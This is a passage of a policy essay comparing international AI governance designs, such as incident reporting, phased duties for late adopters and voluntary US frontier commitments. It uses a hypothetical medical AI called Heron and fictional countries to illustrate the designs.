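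Reporting is the best design for Esmar to start with. It needs an office, a form and a few people who can read the reports, but no laboratory. It is also the most likely way to discover the wrong doses, since Heron's developer may have no staff who speak Esmari. Police in Dorland could use the same channel to describe the voice fraud, and the company could then close the gang's accounts.

Critics can object that people will not report incidents. A nurse may not know that Heron was at fault, a company may fear a lawsuit, and a country that reports honestly will look more dangerous than one that reports nothing. Aviation has dealt with part of this problem by investigating near misses without assigning blame, a principle Gomez and colleagues cite. A country could apply this principle by promising not to use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, while still letting injured patients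 sue.

Some harms also happen constantly. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If this level always counts as an international incident, officials will soon ignore the alerts. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses exceed an agreed level. Developers would first have to measure the same things in the same way, which they do not yet do.

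Reporting is one of the few designs that still helps after a company publishes a model's weights. If someone uses the altered copy of Heron to attack a hospital in Dorland, Dorland's government can warn others about the method. But nobody has a list of who downloaded the model, so the secretariat would have to warn every member, and the warnings would not remove the copies.

### Money and time for late adopters

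Under phased duties, Esmar would accept the same standards as Corvia but meet them later, with help. It might open an incident office in the first year, test medical AI in Esmari by the third and supervise other risky uses by the fifth. Richer members would pay for staff, training and computing, and for a testing centre that Esmar shared with its neighbours. If the money came late, the deadlines would move back too. The Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer similarly gave developing countries later deadlines and a fund to help them comply.

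Governments have more reason to sign on to a safety standard if they expect help, and they ranked capacity-building first in the UN's consultation on AI. African evaluators' experience shows what that help should include. Adan and colleagues studied twelve projects and found that none had all three things a lasting institution needs: its own computing power, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. Kenya's AI safety institute has the team and the mandate, but no documented computing power of its own. Another project, IrokoBench, relied on support from five short-term sources.

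Regional evaluators would need more than computers. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. Their staff were credited for collecting the images but did not design the evaluation or analyse the results. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics processor, but the hospitals lacked expertise and a say in the research. Adan and colleagues therefore want regional evaluators to control their own priorities, methods and publications.

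One objection to giving governments extra time is that it helps them but not patients. If Heron injures 60 people every three months, waiting two more years to test it would mean 480 more injuries. Tying each duty to how AI is used, instead of to a fixed date, would address this. Esmar would have to test a dosing tool before its clinics adopted it, but could take longer to test AI that sorts job applications if few employers used it. Donors would then need to fund testing first for the uses that were growing fastest.

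Open weights have an advantage here. A regional centre could download Heron and test it in Esmari as often as it liked, without asking the company for access. It could also examine the altered copy and tell clinics how to recognise it.

### What would happen to Heron

The table assumes that each government keeps its promises, so it shows the most each design could achieve. Mutual recognition here means relying on a foreign test result without extra local tests.

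| Design | Help with attacks on power grids | Wrong doses in Esmari | Voice fraud from Esmar | Altered copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier floor | Probably found before release | Probably missed | Safeguards might limit it | Less dangerous if testers removed the safeguards first |
| Certified countries | Found if Corvia's regulator is good | Missed without health standards | Little effect | Little effect |
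| Mutual recognition | Found unless the one tester errs | Missed | Little effect | Little effect |
| Incident reporting | Found after an attack or near miss | Found after the first injuries | Accounts closed after complaints | Warnings, but no recall |
| Phased duties with help | Little effect at first | Found once the centre tests in Esmari | Better policing, if donors pay for it | Centre can study it and warn clinics |

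A frontier floor and incident reporting would complement each other best, because evaluators would work before a release and incident offices after it. Neither requires Esmar to have a laboratory. The floor would fail without the consent of a few powerful governments, and reporting would fail without honest work in many ordinary offices.

A reporting agreement could start without the host states. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many gaps in their own law before there is international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had at least one provision in each of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only five had more than one provision in every area, so most would still have much work to do.

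### The case against uniform standards

Different rules let governments learn from each other, as Smuha argues. Suppose Heron injures 240 patients a year in Esmar but also prevents 400 injuries that doctors would otherwise have caused. If Dorland is the same size, it avoids the 240 injuries by blocking Heron but suffers the 400. If both countries keep good records, Dorland's regulator will learn that the block causes more injuries than it prevents.

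This argument is weaker for harms that cross borders, such as an attack on a power grid. It therefore supports the frontier floor, which sets a uniform rule on dangerous capabilities and lets rules on everyday uses vary.

Uniform standards may also reflect the priorities of the countries that write them. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI treaty. Five were Latin American, the other six were rich, and none were from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Kenya wrote its own tasks for the joint test, but others set the categories of harm.

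Local priorities can lead to stricter rules as well as lighter ones. Schwab and colleagues count draft rules from Kenya and Nigeria among the most demanding for AI providers in their sample. A uniform standard that barred countries from going further might weaken protection in both countries.

Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a developer earning $10 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $10 million. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies discussed a voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models at the White House. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies that attended agreed to the framework and that smaller laboratories were unhappy. Fortune (2026) found that the White House did not plan to publish it and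 that only a select group of companies would know the details. Start-ups outside that group therefore cannot prepare for the reviews, and foreign governments cannot copy the framework or object to its terms.

Trager and colleagues' proposal deserves the same suspicion, because two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which could get licences for models and data centres far more easily than a new company could. The proposal may still be sound, and its computing thresholds would spare most small firms. But before governments settle standards, they should publish drafts and hear from small developers and from countries that only use AI.

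### The American preference for voluntary rules

The United States has chosen company commitments over binding duties. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September 2026, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its four parts are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It leaves room for later federal legislation.

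One advantage of voluntary rules is speed. Six companies signed the American commitment in a single day, while the EU has spent years writing its AI Act and then postponed parts of it. Companies can change a test as soon as it stops being useful, without waiting for a legislature. They can also examine a model during training, long before any foreign regulator could see it. A domestic commitment can also gain signatories that an international one does not. Google, Meta and xAI signed the American commitment but not the Paris Call, another voluntary text, six weeks later.

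Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is more sceptical and sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

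Under self-regulation, a company might keep its promises only while they don't hurt its business. Suppose Heron's developer has signed a similar commitment and learns that an audit would delay the launch by two months, while a rival is ready to release now. If it skipped the audit, it would risk only its reputation, because a "morally binding" promise carries no fine. Independent auditors could raise that risk, but how much would depend on who chose and paid them and whether they could publish their findings. Officials in Esmar would benefit only if the findings reached them.

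Congress could turn the same four parts into law, which would make them much like a frontier floor for American developers. No Chinese company has signed the commitment, so China would have to adopt similar duties before the floor covered both main host states.
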